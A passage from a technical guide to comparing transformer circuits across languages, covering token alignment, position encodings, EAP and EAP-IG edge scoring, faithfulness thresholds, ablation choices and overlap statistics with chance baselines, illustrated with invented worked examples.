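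Small effects can also add up until they outrank large ones. In the invented pair, suppose edge A scores 3 at one position only, and edge B scores 0.5 at every position. B totals 2 over the four English tokens but 3.5 over the seven Spanish tokens, so prompt length alone moves it from below A to above A. To estimate the size of this problem, Haklay and colleagues compared summing over positions with taking the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the control.

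Schemas reduce both problems but don't remove them, because the scores are still added within each span and averaged over prompts. Cancellation between prompts needs a separate correction. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, half of the pairs have the higher rating in the clean prompt and half in the corrupted one. The raw scores from the two halves would cancel, so the paper adjusts the signs of the scores before adding them.

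Ignoring position also discards where a head reads from. Haklay and colleagues give each head separate query, key and value edges to every earlier token. The query and key determine how much the head attends to a token, and the value determines what it copies from there. Suppose a head copies grammatical number from the subject in English and tense from the adverb in Spanish. If both circuits contain the head and its connections to the same later components, they look identical once the edges between positions are merged. The judge study finds its circuits with position-aware edges but removes the positions before scoring overlap. This makes prompts with different layouts comparable, but the overlap scores cannot distinguish a head that reads the same part of the prompt in both formats from one that doesn't.

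### Word assembly in the early layers

Even perfect alignment would not make the early layers comparable if the model has to assemble words from several tokens in one language but not in the other. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this assembly by splitting English words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token, so that "poor" became po|or. They measured success by canonicity, the similarity late in the model between the vector at the last piece and the model's vector for the intact word.

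They then paired words that share their last piece, such as po|or and err|or, where the model reconstructs "poor" well and "error" badly. Copying the attention output at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run, in layer 1 alone (counting from 0), closed 53% of the gap in similarity to "poor". Three attention heads accounted for most of this. In pairs that share their first piece, such as fo|lder and fo|od, copying the attention output made almost no difference, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53% of the gap. Evidently, attention brings information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two.

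The same kind of patch closed about 6% of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words. A circuit search would therefore tend to include these early heads when the subject is split into several tokens and leave them out when it is a single token. If Spanish nouns split more often than English nouns, the Spanish circuit will contain extra early components even if the model handles agreement the same way afterwards. Attention patterns would differ too. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last token of a split word attends to the preceding tokens more than a single-token word does in layers 1 and 2, and less in later layers.

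Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. The vector at the last piece contained enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces pass information along to the last one. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces together, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Patching only the last piece in an early layer misses any information still at the middle pieces, so there is good reason to patch the whole span in early layers.

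All of this evidence comes from English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained replacement for a model's MLPs that breaks their activity into many features, few of which are active at a time. A feature in one layer can contribute to the output of several later layers. Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages.

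In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were the most widely shared, while the early and late layers were more language-specific. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53, although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language. Arabic fragments were also more often meaningless on their own (89%, against 58% in English). Harrasse and colleagues report that the layers up to layer 3 mainly put Arabic words back together, and that Arabic text still activated the same shared features in the middle layers.

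This supports the idea that two languages can differ early and share the rest, but the scores alone do not prove it, because many features in the first layer respond to a single token. Arabic and English share few tokens, so these features would look language-specific even if both languages went through the same assembly steps. Harrasse and colleagues also found that connections from the token embeddings to the features needed for the answer were weaker in languages with more fragmentation (a correlation of −0.82). Those languages also differ in script, grammar and other ways, so fragmentation may not be the only cause.

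A sensible response is to report overlap separately for early, middle and late layers. When two languages have different token counts, low overlap only in the early layers is weak evidence that the model handles the grammar differently.

### Position information inside the activations

An activation can also contain information about its position in the prompt. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, which puts this information in the residual stream. If a researcher copies the vector for "bakers" from position 3 into position 6 of the Spanish prompt, the model receives information about position 3 along with the plural noun. Later heads that use position may attend to the wrong tokens as a result.

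Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings instead. They add nothing to the residual stream. Each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, and the match between a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* then depends only on the distance between them:

(R(*m*)q) · (R(*n*)k) = q · R(*n* − *m*)k

Here R(*m*) is the rotation for position *m*. Storing a key after its rotation and inserting it at another position can cause an error. Suppose a key and a query have length 1, point in the same direction before rotation, and turn by 0.5 radians per position. If the query is at "aquí", position 7, and the key belongs at position 6, their dot product is cos(0.5) = 0.88. But a key stored at position 3 keeps that position's rotation, so the dot product becomes cos(2) = −0.42. Real heads rotate many pairs of coordinates at different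 speeds, but the error arises in the same way. The swap can therefore fail even though the model would have used the content correctly with the right rotation.

With rotary models, the researcher can store keys before the rotation, or patch the residual stream and let the model calculate new keys. Values are never rotated, so they don't have this problem. For models with learned positions, lengthening one prompt is probably the most practical solution. Adding three neutral tokens before the English example would move "bakers" to position 6 and "here" to position 7, matching "os" and "aquí". The researcher should then confirm that the longer prompt still gives the right answer.

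The type of position encoding also affects how many layers a model needs to assemble tokens into words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) notes that position information is important in this process. Across twelve models, Busigin and Pinter found that those with rotary encoding needed 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned positions needed 5 to 10. BLOOM, which lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows, was in between. Busigin and Pinter suspect that models with learned positions first have to work out which token comes immediately before, but they have not tested this. A cut-off such as "ignore the first three layers" may therefore suit Llama but be far too early for GPT-2.

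### Checking an alignment

Moving the patch by one token tests the choice of position and takes little compute. In the Spanish example, patching "os" in an early layer should recover much more than patching "ader", which comes before the ending and can reflect number only through the article. It should also recover more than patching "aquí", until the layer where attention has copied the number there. If all three positions score about the same in an early layer, the claim that the model reads number at the end of the subject has little support.

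Another check is to patch a role that should not matter, which must come after the first word that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Everything before that word is identical in both runs, so patching "Ahora" recovers exactly zero in any model. In a swap between languages, a better control is to put the English vector for "here" into the Spanish subject position. If this changes the verb as much as the vector for "bakers" does, the swap is probably just disrupting the sentence.

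The most informative check is to repeat the comparison within one language, using words with different token counts. If circuits for one-token and three-token English nouns overlap no more than the English and Spanish circuits do, tokenization could explain the entire difference between the languages. Gidi and colleagues could run a version of this check with their Spanish verbs by comparing those like *comer*, whose forms are single tokens, with those like *meter* and *esconder*.

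Naturally split words tend to be rarer, and rarity alone can change a circuit. Busigin and Pinter's artificial splits avoid this problem by keeping the word the same, but the model does not always recognize the split word. Llama2-7B made nearly the same predictions for ad|vanced as for the whole word, but with advance|d it seemed to treat the "d" as the start of a new word and predicted continuations such as "raft". Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. A researcher using this check should keep only splits that leave the prediction unchanged, so that the comparison doesn't include words the model has misinterpreted.

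## Finding a circuit in each condition and setting a faithfulness threshold

Once the prompts and token positions match, the researcher can search for a circuit in each condition. Automatic methods score every edge, select the edges with the largest scores, prune those that don't connect to the output, and test whether the remaining edges reproduce the model's behaviour. Choices in these steps can produce a larger circuit for one language than for another. This difference lowers the overlap score even if the model does the same thing in both languages.

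### Scoring the edges

The direct way to score an edge is to patch in its corrupted activation during a clean run and record how far the recovery measure falls. This takes a separate run for every edge, so it becomes very slow in large models.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects together, using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the model's score would change if an activation changed slightly. Hanna and colleagues define a loss L, which is the recovery measure with its sign reversed, and give the score of the edge from node *u* to node *v* as

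EAP score (*u* → *v*) = (*z*′(*u*) − *z*(*u*)) · ∇L(*v*)

Here *z*(*u*) and *z*′(*u*) are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇L(*v*) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt. The score is the change in *u*'s output multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to it. If *u* outputs (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (−1.5, 0.2), the score is (−2)(−1.5) + (0)(0.2) = 3. This predicts that corrupting the edge would lower the logit difference by 3. The procedure needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

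EAP's estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient at the clean prompt is close to zero. If the model gives the right verb nearly all the probability, a slight change in the number signal barely changes that probability, although replacing the signal entirely would flip the verb. With a probability-based measure, EAP could therefore miss edges in the language where the model is most confident but find them in another.

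EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts:

EAP-IG score (*u* → *v*) = (*z*′(*u*) − *z*(*u*)) · (1/K) Σ ∇L(*v*) at input *z*′ + (*k*/K)(*z* − *z*′), for *k* = 1 to K

In this formula, *z* and *z*′ written alone are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and K is the number of steps. The loss is usually still changing at some of the blends. Blending works position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens. The method can also use KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities are from the normal ones. EAP cannot, because on the unpatched clean prompt the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

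Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges, mainly because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG scored that edge highly and found much smaller faithful circuits. On name completion, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8. A circuit may therefore fail a threshold because the search was poor.

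They used five steps, and found that averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on every task except agreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used 200 steps and proposed a further correction called CEAP. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if most of an activation's movement happens in a few of them, so CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Wu and colleagues constructed a function with two branches, where patching the first changes the output by 2/3 and patching the second changes it by 1. EAP-IG ranks the first branch higher because its activation moves fastest where it has no effect on the output. In language models, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's but more stable when the data changed.

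### Selecting, pruning and testing

The simplest way to select edges is to take the *n* with the largest absolute scores. This often picks up nodes with no path from the input or no path to the output, which contribute nothing and have to be pruned. On the agreement task, pruning removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. Hanna and colleagues therefore used a greedy search that starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. This gives every selected node a path to the output, but some may still have no path from the input and need pruning. Researchers should report the number of edges left after pruning, because two circuits that started with 1,000 edges each may end up different sizes.

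To test the circuit, they corrupt every edge outside it, run the model on the clean prompt and calculate

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

where *m* is the circuit's score on the recovery measure, and *b* and *b*′ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. If the logit difference is +3 on clean prompts, −2 on corrupted prompts and +2.25 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 4.25/5 = 0.85.

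Some papers leave out *b*′. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. This hardly matters on name completion, where Hanna and colleagues measured a corrupted score of just 0.03 logits. On agreement, the clean and corrupted scores were 0.16 and −0.16 (as differences in probability). A circuit scoring 0.112 has a faithfulness of 0.85 by the formula above, but only 0.70 if *b*′ is left out. An 85% threshold may therefore be much stricter in one paper than in another.

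The faithfulness test is necessary because a plausible list of components can still fail it. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built name-completion circuit had zero faithfulness.

### A fixed size or a fixed faithfulness

The researcher also has to decide when to stop adding edges. One option is to give every condition the same number of edges. The other is to take the smallest circuit in each condition that reaches a faithfulness threshold, such as the 85% that Hanna and colleagues required.

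The threshold looks fairer, since each circuit then accounts for about the same share of the model's behaviour. But it is much harder to reach in a condition where the full model shows only a small difference between clean and corrupted prompts. In this invented example, both circuits fall short of the full model by 0.4 logits:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's difference (*b* − *b*′) | 5 logits | 0.5 logits |
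| Circuit's shortfall | 0.4 logits | 0.4 logits |
| Faithfulness | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Largest shortfall allowed at 85% | 0.75 logits | 0.075 logits |

The English circuit passes comfortably, while the Spanish search has to keep adding edges until the shortfall is below 0.075 logits. Suppose the English circuit needs 200 edges and the Spanish circuit needs 500, and the edges rank in the same order in both languages. The Spanish circuit then contains the entire English circuit, but their IoU is only 200/500 = 0.40, because the IoU of two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. A researcher who sees 0.40 could easily report, wrongly, that most of the mechanism is language-specific.

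Real tasks differ in the same way. In GPT-2 small, the clean and corrupted prompts are 12.84 logits apart on the capital-to-country task and 3.77 apart on name completion. At an 85% threshold, a circuit can therefore fall short by 1.93 logits on capitals but only 0.57 on names. Hanna and colleagues also took the smallest circuit that passed on each task, whether it came from true patching or from EAP-IG with KL divergence. That keeps the circuits compact, but some of the difference between two tasks' circuits could come from the search method. Using one method throughout would be better for comparing languages, even if some circuits end up larger.

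Even large circuits may also fail to meet a threshold. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, increasing the circuit size to try to bring the average departure from perfect faithfulness below 0.2. On name completion in GPT-2 small, the average was still not below 0.2 at 6,000 edges, almost a fifth of the model's edges.

Giving both languages the same number of edges removes the limit that unequal sizes place on IoU. With 200 edges each, the two circuits in the invented example would have an IoU of 1. But equal sizes can hide unequal quality. If 200 edges reach a faithfulness of 0.92 in English and 0.20 in Spanish, the comparison covers most of the English mechanism but possibly only a fragment of the Spanish one. If one language needs 100 edges and the other 300, a fixed size of 300 adds 200 weak edges to the smaller circuit, and the ranking of those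 edges may be mostly noise. Size also affects the overlap score itself, because two circuits that each contain nearly the whole model will overlap almost completely regardless of what the model does.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how small differences distort faithfulness. They measured unfaithfulness, defined as |1 − faithfulness|, so 0 is perfect and overshooting counts as much as falling short. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt so that no circuit was a compromise between prompts, but unfaithfulness still varied enormously. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with only 31 edges but about 80 for a larger circuit.

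A bigger circuit should be closer to the full model, but it can still have an unfaithfulness score of 80 because the score is a ratio. If the full model's difference were 0.005 in probability, a circuit that missed it by 0.4 would score 80. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's difference was close to zero, and that the raw gap between circuit and model was generally smaller on those prompts than on others. The low score at 31 edges is weak evidence of a good circuit, because on a single prompt a poor circuit can match the model's output by chance. Wu and colleagues suggest giving each size the worst score found at that size or any larger one.

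These correlations mostly held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with some exceptions when the task was predicting a later year. They also support the assumption behind the English and Spanish example. When the full difference shrinks, the shortfall shrinks by a smaller proportion, so faithfulness gets worse. Wu and colleagues trace this to how the edge scores are distributed. The strongest edges contribute much more on prompts with a large difference, while the weak ones change little. On prompts with a small difference, the scores are spread more evenly, so the same number of edges accounts for a smaller share of the total. If languages behave as prompts do, a language with a weak signal will need more edges to pass a threshold, even if its strongest edges are the same.

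They call the variation between prompts "largely benign", which is reasonable for the extreme values but probably too generous for the rest. They report that a circuit of fixed size really does capture a smaller share of a small effect. Miller and colleagues tested the hand-built name-completion circuit and found some prompts with a faithfulness in the tens of thousands of percent, which is hard to explain except by a tiny denominator. But the middle half of the prompts also covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, which a few extreme prompts cannot produce. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation (2024)* likewise reports that small changes in the input can make a circuit lose its explanatory power.

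The method of averaging over prompts determines how much extreme values affect the result. If the full difference is 5 logits on one prompt and the circuit recovers 4.6, while on another the full difference is 0.5 and the circuit recovers 0.1, the average of the two ratios is (0.92 + 0.20)/2 = 0.56, but the ratio of the sums is 4.7/5.5 = 0.85. Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of sums, which gives less weight to prompts where the full difference is small. It also fits the search better, because the search averages edge scores over prompts without dividing by each prompt's difference. Averaging the ratios can also give the higher value, and Miller and colleagues found that it gave substantially higher values on name completion.

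The ratio of sums solves the problem only within a condition. If the model responds weakly to nearly all the Spanish prompts, the sum is small too, and the 85% threshold remains harder to reach in Spanish than in English.

### What replaces the activations outside the circuit

Testing a circuit requires ablation, or overwriting activations to remove the information they carry. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Resampled ablation, which Hanna and colleagues used in their test, replaces it with its value on a corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of ablation settings.

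The values that replace ablated activations determine what the circuit has to compute itself. Mean and resampled ablation keep whatever is constant across the prompts, while zero ablation removes it. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". They compiled it from a written program, so they know exactly how it works. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit has to include that edge under zero ablation but can omit it under resampled ablation, because the corrupted run supplies the same positions. Both circuits are correct answers to different questions. In name completion, a zero-ablation circuit would also need the parts that make the model output a name at all, while a mean-ablation circuit would not.

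Replacing activations with zeros can also take a model far outside its normal activations, so most recent work uses mean or resampled ablation. These two methods also give different scores. The hand-built name-completion circuit scored 87% in its original test, which used mean ablation. Resampled ablation gave systematically lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes. Even with mean ablation, the score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average, so the average should be computed from the same number of prompts in every language.

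Resampled ablation can add misleading information as well as remove the right information. In a task about which of three sports a player plays, the model was right about a third of the time when all of it was mean-ablated, as expected from guessing. With resampled ablation it was right 0% of the time, because every corrupted prompt named a player of a different sport and pushed the model towards that answer. The test is therefore harder in a condition where the corrupted prompts favour a wrong answer than in one where they favour no answer.

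The type of ablation can also change which circuit a search finds. *Explaining the Explainer* (Van Breda and Acar, 2026) studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes an equation to fit it. The paper searched for the smallest set of attention heads and other components that still produced a given mathematical operator. Judged by accuracy, the logarithm circuit had 50 components with mean ablation and 84 with resampled ablation, and the sine circuit had 57 and 63. The paper describes resampled circuits as consistently larger, but both logarithm circuits had 47 components when judged by logits. The transformer is not a language model, and its circuits cover 40% to 78% of its components, so the sizes may not carry over. Still, using mean ablation in one condition and resampled ablation in the other could produce circuits of 50 and 84 components, whose IoU cannot exceed 0.60.

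Faithfulness scores also depend on whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives. Under node ablation, an intact node can still send clean information along connections outside the circuit. Edge ablation cuts those connections. It gave the name-completion circuit substantially higher scores, even though it seems stricter, and at the token positions specified for the circuit the median was well over 100%. This is presumably because some of the connections it cuts normally work against the right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for any circuit defined by its edges, and ablation at specific positions for any circuit defined by positions.

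When using mean ablation to compare agreement circuits in English and Spanish, it is better to average over each language's prompts separately. An average over Spanish prompts preserves the information that the text is Spanish. Averaging over both languages together would remove much of that information, so the Spanish circuit would also need whatever components keep the output in Spanish. The two circuits would then overlap less, even if agreement worked identically in both languages.

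### Faithful circuits that are incomplete

A circuit is complete if it contains every component that matters for the task, including those that lower the score. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a group of heads adds 6 logits to the right answer and a suppressing head subtracts 1, for a full difference of 5. A circuit with all of these heads has a faithfulness of 1, but so does a circuit that leaves out the suppressing head and a promoting head worth 1 logit. If the search returns the complete circuit in English and the incomplete one in Spanish, the two circuits will not fully overlap, even though the model does the same thing in both languages.

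Selecting edges by absolute score helps because it includes strong negative edges as readily as positive ones, but it may not be enough. On the task of naming a thing's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness, while circuits from true patching scores fell far short. Hanna and colleagues caution that EAP-IG might have scored better because it missed important heads that work against the right answer. A threshold should therefore have an upper limit as well. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 is further from the model's behaviour than one with 0.85, and it probably lacks some suppressing components.

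Backup heads, like those Wang and colleagues found, are even easier to miss because patching them on normal prompts has almost no effect. The faithfulness test won't reveal them either, since it keeps the regular heads intact. If the regular heads are weaker in Spanish, the backups may be active there and enter only the Spanish circuit. The overlap score would then make a difference in how often the model uses its backup heads look like a difference in components.

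One way to look for backups is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model can still do the task, something outside the circuit must be able to do it. Van Breda and Acar required accuracy to fall below 25% in this test. With resampled ablation, removing the sine circuit left the right operator among the model's top three choices 28% of the time, so the circuit failed. But ablating every component still left the right operator in the top three 24% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a backup. Researchers should always report the accuracy that remains after ablating everything next to the result.

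A more thorough test is to ablate the same random components in both the circuit and the full model and check that the two still behave alike. Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute and that there is no obvious way to choose the random ablations. Most comparisons will have to use the removal test instead, which can detect backups but is poorly suited to finding missing suppressors.

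### Sweeping sizes and thresholds

Since neither a single size nor a single threshold is neutral, the best approach is to report a range of both. Hanna and colleagues already searched at sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 where necessary, so a sweep adds little work. With invented numbers, the result for two languages might look like this:

| Edges in each circuit | English faithfulness | Spanish faithfulness | Edge IoU at equal size |
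|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The smallest of these sizes that reach 85% are 200 edges in English and 500 in Spanish. If the two circuits share 180 edges, their IoU is 180/520 = 0.35. Reporting only this figure would suggest much less sharing than the equal-size scores of about 0.6, but most of the gap comes from the difference in size. An IoU of about 0.35 at every equal size would be much stronger evidence that the circuits differ. The same sweep should cover several thresholds, such as 70%, 80% and 90%, because a conclusion that holds only at 85% is fragile.

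The paper should also give *b*, *b*′ and the raw shortfall for each condition. The raw shortfall alone is not a good threshold. When the full difference is 0.5 logits, an empty circuit falls short by only 0.5, so a rule that allows a shortfall of 0.4 would accept a circuit that recovers only 0.1 logits. If the full difference is very small throughout a language, it may be better to exclude that language than to pick a rule that makes it pass. Hanna and colleagues similarly excluded individual prompts from the category task when GPT-2 small's probability difference was below 0.1.

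Finally, a researcher can test whether signal strength alone explains the larger circuit. In the example, the researcher would select English prompts whose full difference is as small as the typical Spanish one and repeat the search on them. If the English circuit now also needs about 500 edges, it was smaller before because the signal was stronger, and its smaller size is not evidence that the two languages use different mechanisms.

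## Scoring overlap between nodes and edges

After finding a circuit in each condition, a researcher can count the nodes or edges that the circuits share. The count means little until the researcher normalizes it and compares it with the overlap expected between unrelated circuits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the proportion of shared nodes but cautions that an exact figure is hard to give, partly because the field has no well-defined rule for which components belong in a circuit.

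### What each score measures

In this table, an item is a node or an edge.

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | shared items ÷ items in either circuit | How close are the circuits to being identical? |
| Overlap coefficient | shared items ÷ size of the smaller circuit | Does the larger circuit contain the smaller one? |
| One-way recall | shared items ÷ size of one chosen circuit | How much of this circuit is in the other? |
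| Top-*k* overlap | items in both top-*k* lists ÷ *k* | Are the most important items the same? |
| Correlation of score maps | correlation over every item in the model | Do the scores rise and fall together? |
| Importance-weighted overlap | sum of each item's lower score ÷ sum of its higher score | How much of the importance is in the same places? |

IoU, the overlap coefficient and recall depend only on which nodes or edges are in each circuit, so an edge that barely made it into the circuit counts as much as the most important one.

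For two circuits of equal size, the overlap coefficient and recall both equal the same number, *f*, and IoU = *f*/(2 − *f*). *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5% of edges for prompts with a low anchor (a number that can bias an estimate) with the top 5% for prompts with a high anchor. The two circuits shared about two thirds of their edges, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.5.

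*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found mean IoUs between 0.30 and 0.66 for the top 5% of edges on variants of the same task. For equal-sized circuits, these scores mean that about 46% to 80% of each circuit's edges are also in the other, though the paper describes the variants as sharing at most a moderate fraction of their edges. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), node circuits for three sequence operations (reverse, swap and shift) had IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and overlap coefficients around 0.60. Equal-sized circuits with an overlap coefficient of 0.60 would have an IoU of 0.43, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from their formulas rather than from differences in circuit size.

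If the circuits include token positions, the same edge at two positions should count as two items. *The Validation Gap* counts shared edges separately at each position.

Hanna and colleagues called for scores that take importance into account, because plain overlap treats the often crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP like any other. They also encouraged researchers to publish their edge scores. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle suggest a weighted recall, which measures how much of one circuit another covers, weighting each edge by its score in the circuit being covered. Their pilot experiments with cosine similarity and a weighted edit distance (the summed differences between normalized edge scores) were discouraging, because both gave very similar values for all circuits. They think this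 is probably because EAP and EAP-IG rank edges better than they estimate the size of each edge's effect.

### Circuits of different sizes

Suppose a 100-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 400-edge circuit. Their IoU is 100/400 = 0.25, and their overlap coefficient is 100/100 = 1. The large circuit's recall of the small one is 1, and the small circuit's recall of the large one is 0.25. If a paper reports both recall values, *r*₁ and *r*₂, readers can calculate the other two scores. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two recall values, and IoU = 1/(1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ − 1).

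A high overlap coefficient can be misleading because a large circuit will contain much of any small one. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, while the circuit for a task about the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Recall seemed to depend mostly on circuit size. Large circuits covered the others well but were poorly covered by them, regardless of what the tasks had in common.

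### The overlap expected by chance

The chance floor is the overlap expected between unrelated circuits of the same sizes. If one circuit has *m* items and the other has *n* items drawn at random from the *N* in the model, each item in the first circuit has a probability of *n*/*N* of also being in the second. Therefore

expected shared items = *m* × *n*/*N*

Two circuits of size *k* chosen at random from *N* components share *k*²/*N* components on average, which gives an IoU of about (*k*²/*N*)/(2*k* − *k*²/*N*). In GPT-2 small, *N* is 156 for nodes (144 attention heads and 12 MLPs) and 32,491 for edges.

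| | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the model | 156 | 32,491 |
| Items in each circuit | 60 | 600 |
| Expected shared items | 23 | 11 |
| IoU expected by chance | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Lowest IoU with *p* < 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.017 |

An IoU of 0.24 is therefore at chance level for these node circuits but about 26 times chance level for the edge circuits. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a node IoU of at least about 0.25 for every pair of tasks, while the edge IoU was often between 0.05 and 0.15. The edge scores are lower but are stronger evidence against chance overlap, because the chance level for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges is 0.01 or less.

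*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compared pairs of circuits for the same task and found a node IoU of 64.2% and an edge IoU of 4.1% on name completion. The two circuits contained 67.7% and 73.0% of the model's nodes. Random node sets of those sizes would have an IoU of about 54%, so the node score is only modestly above chance.

The chance floor for recall is the share of the model that the covering circuit contains. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compared circuits that each had 5% of a model's parameters and found overlaps of 13% to 18%, against a floor of 5%. The floor for the overlap coefficient is the larger circuit's share of the model. If one circuit has 60 of a model's 156 nodes and the other has 140, the coefficient expected by chance is 0.90.

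### Testing whether an overlap beats chance

The hypergeometric test gives the probability that random circuits would overlap at least as much as the observed ones. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the probability of exactly *s* shared items is

P(*s*) = C(*n*, *s*) × C(*N* − *n*, *m* − *s*)/C(*N*, *m*)

The *p*-value is the sum of P(*s*) over the observed number of shared items and all higher numbers. The last row of the table comes from this test. The node circuits need 31 shared nodes for significance at the 1% level, and the edge circuits need 20 shared edges.

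A few shared items can be highly significant when the circuits are small. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared sets of ten attention heads and calculated an expected IoU below 0.01. Five shared heads give an IoU of 5/15 = 0.33 and a *p*-value below one in a million. The score moves in large steps at this size, rising to 0.43 with one more shared head and falling to 0.25 with one fewer.

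Zero overlap can be uninformative when there are very many items. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) ranked individual connections in the weight matrices and compared the top ten across checkpoints (saved versions of a model). None of the top-ten lists overlapped on any of nine tasks, but neither did the random lists, so *p* was 1. The top ten heads had a mean IoU of 0.0058, against 0.0053 by chance (*p* = 0.60). Because chance overlap is already at or near zero, a test like this cannot show that two circuits differ.

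Some papers divide the overlap by a chance value. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the 99th percentile of a permutation null, the distribution of overlaps after random shuffling. That percentile was exactly zero for small circuits, which makes the ratio meaningless. If edges were drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2 small, the percentile would also be zero for any two circuits of 18 edges or fewer.

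An overlap can also be small even when its ratio to chance is high. The judge study ran two gradient-based searches and ACDC, a slower method that prunes edges iteratively, on the same prompts. At 200 edges per circuit, ACDC's edge overlap with the other two methods was 6.6 to 24.5 times the chance value, but only 6 to 10 edges appeared in all three circuits.

Conversely, circuits can differ even when their similarity score is close to 1. Makou and colleagues examined how the importance of shared edges was spread over token positions. In Pythia-1.4B, the cosine similarity between these profiles was 0.994 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.990 for circuits from different bands. They then reassigned the band labels in 14,400 ways and found that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the bands did not matter (*p* = 0.0001), so the difference is probably real, though tiny.

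### Why random edges are too easy to beat

Real circuits all have to connect the input to the logits, and many pass through the same few hubs, such as the first MLP, so they are not scattered randomly over the model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found every MLP in every circuit, and nearly all the edges shared by all tasks connected one MLP to another. The median IoU between tasks was only 0.11, but almost every pair overlapped significantly under the hypergeometric test. The researchers note that the significance of these overlaps depends on how a random circuit is modeled.

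Suppose two 600-edge circuits in GPT-2 small include the same 100 hub edges, and the other 500 edges in each are chosen at random. They will share about 100 + 500²/32,391 = 108 edges, for an IoU of 0.10. The hypergeometric test would strongly reject the hypothesis that this overlap is due to chance, even though the tasks have only the hubs in common.

However, hubs may not explain all of the overlap in real models. When Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle removed the shared MLP network, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Some of the removed edges must not have been common to every circuit, because shared edges that made up half of each circuit would alone give an IoU of at least 1/3. The remaining overlap could still come from smaller hubs that many tasks use.

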